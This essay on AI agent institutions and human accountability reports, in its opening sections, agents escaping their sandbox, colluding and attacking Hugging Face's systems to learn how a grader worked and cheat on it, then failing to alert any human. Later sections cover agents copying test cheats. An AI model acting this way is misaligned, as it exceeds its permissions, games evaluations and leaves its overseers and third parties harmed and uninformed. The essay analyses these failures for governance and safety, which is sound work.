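Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Instead of giving up, some agents found ways to message each other and reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test was graded so they could cheat.

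Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI then invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board at its busiest took part.

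All three failures that Hammond describes appeared. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause, but they also cooperated well. They divided the work, assigned owners to shared tasks and created rules for pausing or vetoing actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Several agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to gather information for the rest.

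The agents had in effect built a small institution, and it sometimes restrained its members. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited objections. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as manipulative. But the institution could also remove an agent's doubts. An agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another wrote "GO", though neither had authority over the other or permission from a person. Törnberg treats the episode as a warning that institutions also grow out of their members' habits, so designers can't assume that agents will follow the official rules.

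Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some thought it unethical. A few declined to join, and OpenAI reports that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. However, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. They already knew how to produce answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers.

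These agents were alike in several ways. About 95 percent ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also says that its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for.

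The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts, some of which recorded misconduct by other copies of the same model. They caught several mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. The overall numbers are fairly reliable because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but judgements about motives are less reliable.

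### Whether good rules need good agents

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for relying on rules in *Institutional AI*, a companion to the market experiment with the same main title. They say training can't guarantee an agent's values, because an agent may learn a goal other than the intended one or behave well only when it expects a test. Agents can also drift into collusion while each faithfully does what its owner asked. The designer should therefore make good behaviour the most profitable choice, so that the agent's goals matter less.

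The objection is that incentives work only if someone is willing to apply them, which requires agents that are somewhat prosocial, meaning they care about others' interests. Suppose an agent sees another breaking a rule. Reporting it takes 1 point from the reporter and gives 0.5 points to each of ten agents, including the reporter. The group gains 4 points overall, but the reporter loses 0.5, so a purely selfish agent stays silent. An agent that gave the others' gains even an eighth of the weight it gave its own would report.

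An institution could instead pay 0.6 for each report, which would leave the reporter 0.1 better off. But it would then have to check the reports, because a selfish agent would profit from inventing one whenever doing so cost less than 0.6. Whoever checks the reports also needs a reason to be honest. In the market experiment, simple software could do the checking because every violation showed up in the quantities sold. Most institutions can't measure misconduct that easily, so they still need members who will object to a breach.

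The experiments suggest that both the setting and the model affect whether agents cheat. In Vaid's experiment, gpt-5.6-luna agents rarely cheated alone, but 96 percent cheated after seeing one accepted cheat. In the same setting, 58 percent of agents using gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

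Good behavior in one test may not carry over to a different task or to another model from the same company. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is a reason not to assume that one company has solved the problem, and to have enforceable rules as well as good dispositions.

The July incident also suggests that being prosocial is not enough for an agent to protect people. Many of those agents were generous to one another, and some sacrificed their own tasks for the group. This loyalty helped the attack, and concern for Hugging Face rarely stopped it. Collusion often depends on such loyalty, so an agent must also be willing to disappoint its peers.

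OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task seems impossible. This could help, but a model that distrusts every other agent would also ignore the honest warnings that were so useful in Vaid's experiments. The model would need to distinguish between a teammate pointing out a rule and one offering permission to break it.

### What numbers can and cannot do

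The Foresight Institute's case for many small players is strongest where an agent can profit by breaking an agreement with the others. In the two-firm market above, cheating on the cartel raises a firm's profit by 12.5 percent for one round. If ten firms shared the same cartel, a firm that cheated could triple its profit for that round. The others could still punish it, but cancelling the gain would take about three rounds of lost profits instead of about one. A cartel with more firms is therefore harder to sustain, though patient agents that can watch one another might still sustain it.

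The market experiment had only two firms, and no new firm could enter. A mathematical formula represented the buyers, who had no agents to complain, sue or find another seller. In the world the Foresight Institute wants, the victims of a cartel would have AI agents too. Repeating the experiment with buyers who have agents would be a fairer test of whether AIs with different interests restrain each other, but nobody has done it yet.

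In the July incident, by contrast, an agent that alerted a human would have gained nothing for its task and lost the help of the others. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about six in a million. Their silence suggests that they did not act independently. They ran mostly on one model, faced similar problems and read each other's messages.

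Adding more agents of the same kind would probably not have helped much. OpenAI could have done more by giving the agents a clear way to contact a person and crediting those that used it. An experiment could test this cheaply by giving half of a group such a channel and planting a violation for its members to find. If agents with the channel still don't report the violation, people will have to watch for violations themselves or use monitors that the agents can't influence.

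## Whether institutions that rely on AI stay accountable to people

People who watch AI agents for violations also need the power to act on what they find. Layering should preserve that power, because it keeps an institution's rules, final authority and routes of appeal. But an institution could formally keep all three and still gradually stop serving people.

### How institutions could stop needing people

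*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this worry, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

In their view, institutions serve people today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on people for labour, taxes and cooperation, which may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Companies have to pay workers, who spend their wages as consumers, so companies make what people want.

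If AI does the work instead, this dependence weakens, even though the elections, shops and courts remain. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A crackdown on protesters that disrupts a tenth of all work costs it $7 billion. If wage taxes later bring in only $5 billion and AI companies pay the rest, the same crackdown costs $0.5 billion. Citizens can still vote, but the government has lost a strong financial reason to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Governments also need police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it.

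Culture has been limited in a similar way, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even if it harmed everyone who adopted it.

One institution may not be able to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state just when it no longer depended on them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that protect human jobs.

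The early stages might look like success. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. People could also grow richer while their influence shrinks. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people who delegate more decisions lose the skill to challenge them, and that they can still vote but automated processes hold the actual power.

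How fast this happens depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose two equally large companies compete, and only one requires people to approve its AI's decisions. If approval slows its growth to 8 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent, it still has 41 percent of their combined business after 20 years. If working without approvals lets the rival grow by 30 percent a year, the share of the company that requires approval falls below 14 percent in ten years. A law requiring both to keep human approval would remove the disadvantage, though companies abroad might not have to obey it.

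### Which premises the critics reject

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, rejects the premise that people were ever in control. It argues that, with or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that this rarely happens. It predicts that AIs will be just as divided, since those in China and America are unlikely to collude, and that there will be "checks and balances forever".

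This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's fear of a united bloc, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't need collusion. If a thousand companies each replace their staff for their own reasons, the staff still lose their influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects a different premise, that people who lose their wages must also lose their economic power. People would still own capital, AIs could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned. If people kept most of the money, they would also decide which culture paid. The result could still be very unequal. Suppose ten people share an economy that produces 100, of which 60 is wages, split equally, and 40 is income from capital. One of them owns 90 percent of the capital. AI then raises output to 1,000, all of it capital income:

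| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the main owner | 42 | 900 |
| Income of each other person | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| The nine others' share of all income | 58% | 10% |

If one person in a group of ten owns the AI, everyone could get richer while the other nine lose most of their economic influence to the owner. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this danger but denies that the owner would also lose control, unless the AI were misaligned. It guesses that a loss of control without misalignment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

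The other nine may not find that distinction reassuring. They also depend on the state to protect the property that provides their remaining income, and someone who loses their savings can no longer fall back on a job. The main owner isn't necessarily safe either, because formal power can become ceremonial. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. However, British kings lost their power only after a civil war, an execution and a later overthrow, which suggests that powerful people would notice the loss and resist.

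*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because people will understand a gradual problem better once it begins and can use AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable for problems that people can reverse, but it is riskier if the people who need to object lose their bargaining power first.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes, on sociological grounds, the assumption that society would drift without serious opposition. Jedlička points out that in scenarios of such drift, feedback only ever makes things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening and fight over it. Expectations alone can have large effects. For example, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. There is already some resistance to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans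 opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future will be safe, since conflict over AI could itself be very destructive.

I find no decisive reply among these, but together they narrow the argument.

Cheap AI labour and concentrated ownership are enough for most people to lose their influence. Everyone would lose it only if the most powerful people also gave up control or failed to notice that they were losing it.

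### How often people catch the AI's mistakes

Most layered institutions rely on a person who approves the AI's work. The Quebec arbitration award was overturned because nobody had checked it properly, but even people who do check can miss a great deal.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

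| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI may not stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI, giving each of them six written cases. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85 percent. Those whose advice contained errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent.

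Reviewers can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right. Reviewers as accurate as the very experienced radiologists would correct 23 of its 50 mistakes but get 171 of its 950 correct decisions wrong. These numbers will vary by task, since checking an invoice is easier than grading a scan. But *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

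As AI improves, a human reviewer's signature may therefore add less accuracy. It can still identify someone who must explain the decision, but that person may be unable to explain it without asking the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that following AI advice is not always a loss of control. A person who accepts good advice because it serves their own aims is still in charge. The danger is greater when the reviewer can no longer tell whether the advice serves those aims.

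### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has made the amount of human checking depend on the AI's experience. In October 2026, it began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. If each patient gets one prescription and 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong, the stages look like this:

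| Stage | What a physician checks | Wrong prescriptions to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | 1 |
| Patients 101 to 500 | Every prescription, after the fact | 4 |
| Later patients | A weekly sample | 10 per 1,000 patients |

A perfect record in the first stage would prove little, because 100 prescriptions have a 37 percent chance of containing no errors at this rate. The chance that all 500 are correct is under 1 percent, so the second stage is much better evidence. But a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 2,000 prescriptions has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500.

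An earlier pilot gives an idea of what the weekly samples might achieve. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been allowed to use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, Deseret News (2026) reports. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, but suppose 1 percent of renewals are wrong. Then ten of every 1,000 renewals are wrong, and a random sample of 100 includes one of them on average, with about a 35 percent chance of including none.

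A sample is better at detecting a change in the error rate. Suppose an update raises the rate from 1 to 5 percent, and physicians review 100 renewals each week and investigate if they find at least four errors. If they recognise every error, they have a 74 percent chance of noticing the change in the first week, and they will have a false alarm in about 2 percent of normal weeks. If they miss half the errors, their chance of noticing the change in the first week falls to 24 percent. The state could find out how many errors physicians miss by planting known errors in the sample.

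Checking every renewal would be expensive. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, but two minutes of a physician's time costs $5 at $150 an hour. Less checking makes sense for acne creams, which a patient can usually stop using if they irritate the skin. It is harder to justify for a drug whose misuse could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

Professionals have objected, with limited effect. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In October it added three more pilots, covering acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

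The pilots have two institutional safeguards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't relax a rule unless the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The permissions also last only a year, so someone has to decide whether to continue them. Publishing how many prescriptions physicians checked, and what errors they found, would let patients and the medical board judge that decision.

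### Dependence on a few AI companies

Institutions that look independent may rely on the same few suppliers. Fortune (2026) describes long-standing warnings of "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies develop powerful AI in close cooperation with governments. In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control by a few companies the "number two problem", after the risk to human existence.

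Appeals can become a weaker check when the agency and the appeal body share an AI supplier. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 benefit claims, and an independent appeal body would correct 80 percent of these mistakes, leaving ten. If the appeal body uses the same AI model as the agency, and half of the mistakes come from a flaw in that model, it may miss all of those and correct only 80 percent of the rest. That leaves 30 wrong decisions, which look more reliable than they are because an appeal upheld them.

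An agency can also become dependent on its AI supplier. Suppose it replaces 90 caseworkers, who each cost $70,000 a year, with an AI that costs $1 per decision and makes a million decisions a year. The agency saves $5.3 million a year. But the supplier could later raise the price to almost $6.30 per decision before rehiring the caseworkers became cheaper, and by then they may have found other jobs or forgotten the rules. Keeping some trained staff and testing a second supplier's model on real cases would cost money every year, but would let the agency credibly threaten to leave.

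Freely downloadable models reduce this dependence, because an institution can run one on its own computers and keep the same version for as long as it likes. *Gradual Empowerment?* cites cheap copies of DeepSeek's models as a reason to expect AI to stay decentralised. Someone still has to pay for the computers and check the model. Institutions that download the same model will also share its mistakes.

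### Registering models and agents

Governments can't supervise AI systems that they don't know exist. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes two kinds of register. One would require developers to register their most advanced models before selling access to them. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size and training data, which safety tests they ran, and what they know about its abilities and risks, but the model would not have to pass any test.

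Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. This would give foreign developers a reason to comply, because they would otherwise lose these customers. It would also create an off-switch, since suspending a model's registration would require customers to stop using it.

The off-switch is less useful if many institutions depend on one model. A government that discovered a serious flaw might hesitate to suspend a model that half the country's hospitals used. The threat of suspension would be believable only if hospitals had a tested fallback. Downloaded models are another gap, because a company could run one internally without buying anything from a registered seller. Hadfield leaves open whether the rules should cover this.

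A second register would cover AI agents. Companies already have to register an address where people can serve them with legal papers. An agent's entry would similarly identify the person or company that must answer for its contracts and mistakes. If a shop's AI agent ordered 10,000 chairs and never paid for them, the furniture maker would know whom to sue. The government could also cancel the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and other businesses would then have to stop dealing with it.

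Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let people sue some agents directly, as it does with companies. Those agents would need assets or insurance to pay for the harm they caused. The register would then also support the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs. People can use a register to find out whom to hold responsible, but it does not give them bargaining power, so it addresses only part of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

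The United States has neither register. Hadfield found no registration rules there specifically for AI, though ordinary rules for companies and for products such as medical devices still apply. China registers algorithms and chatbots. Political support for some kind of regulation has grown, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for it in writing. By then the US government had also intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to advanced models, so it can sometimes act without a register.

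### Private regulators that compete for customers

A register helps a government see what companies are doing, but officials may still not know which safety measures to require. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Hadfield proposes regulatory markets, which would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a result that companies must achieve. For example, an AI model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than it already is without AI.
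2. The government licenses several private regulators, which develop their own tests and rules for achieving that result.
3. Every AI developer must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the result, and suspends or cancels the licences of those that don't.

Competition should encourage the regulators to invent cheaper and better tests. FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency, is a partial precedent, but brokers can't choose a competing regulator. Regulatory markets for AI remain a proposal and would need new laws.

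Since developers would choose and pay their own regulators, the regulators might compete by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a regulator would lose all its business if the government cancelled its licence. Suppose a regulator has 50 customers that each pay $2 million a year, and lax rules would attract ten more. Its annual revenue would rise from $100 million to $120 million, but it would lose all of it if the government caught it. Leniency would therefore lower its expected revenue for the year if the chance of getting caught were above about 17 percent. The threshold is lower if the regulator values its future business.

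This works best when failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different regulators within months. Regulators are much harder to compare on preventing disasters, which are rare. If good rules allow one disaster every hundred years on average and lax rules allow one every twenty, the lax regulator still has a 60 percent chance of getting through a decade without one. The government would have to examine the regulator's tests directly, which requires some of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

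The government must also be able to cancel a regulator's licence in practice. If one regulator served most developers, closing it would leave them all unsupervised, so the government might tolerate its failures. For this reason, Hadfield wants several regulators in each field, along with rules against conflicts of interest and an easy way for developers to switch. The government could also assign regulators to developers at random, which would remove most of the reward for being lenient but also some of the reward for being efficient.

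Hadfield accepts that private regulators could come to serve the industry's interests, but thinks this is probably no more likely than with public regulators. Public regulators already face lobbying and tight budgets, and some of their officials hope for jobs in the industry. Her proposal should therefore be compared with the regulation that governments can actually provide, which is still very limited for advanced AI.

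### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Mills says they argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They usually give self-driving cars as an example.

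Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic in the remarks Mills quoted.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

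However, Mills reported that Amodei had taken a different tone in February, saying "we really want to turn it over" to AI when discussing life-and-death decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his November post did not address these remarks. The post did distinguish between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and on that reading his two positions are compatible.

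The distinction is clear for a single car journey but less so inside an institution. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but an AI that decides a million claims a year also settles in practice how strictly the agency applies the law. A small change in the model could cost thousands of families their income. Elected officials could still overrule the AI, but only if they could see the pattern in its decisions and had staff able to apply a different rule.

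*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to give control to an aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". This might be right if people could be sure that the AI was aligned. Until they can, it matters a great deal whether they can take back the decisions they hand over. An agency that uses AI to decide claims could test this by working without it for a week each year and counting how many claims its staff can still decide.
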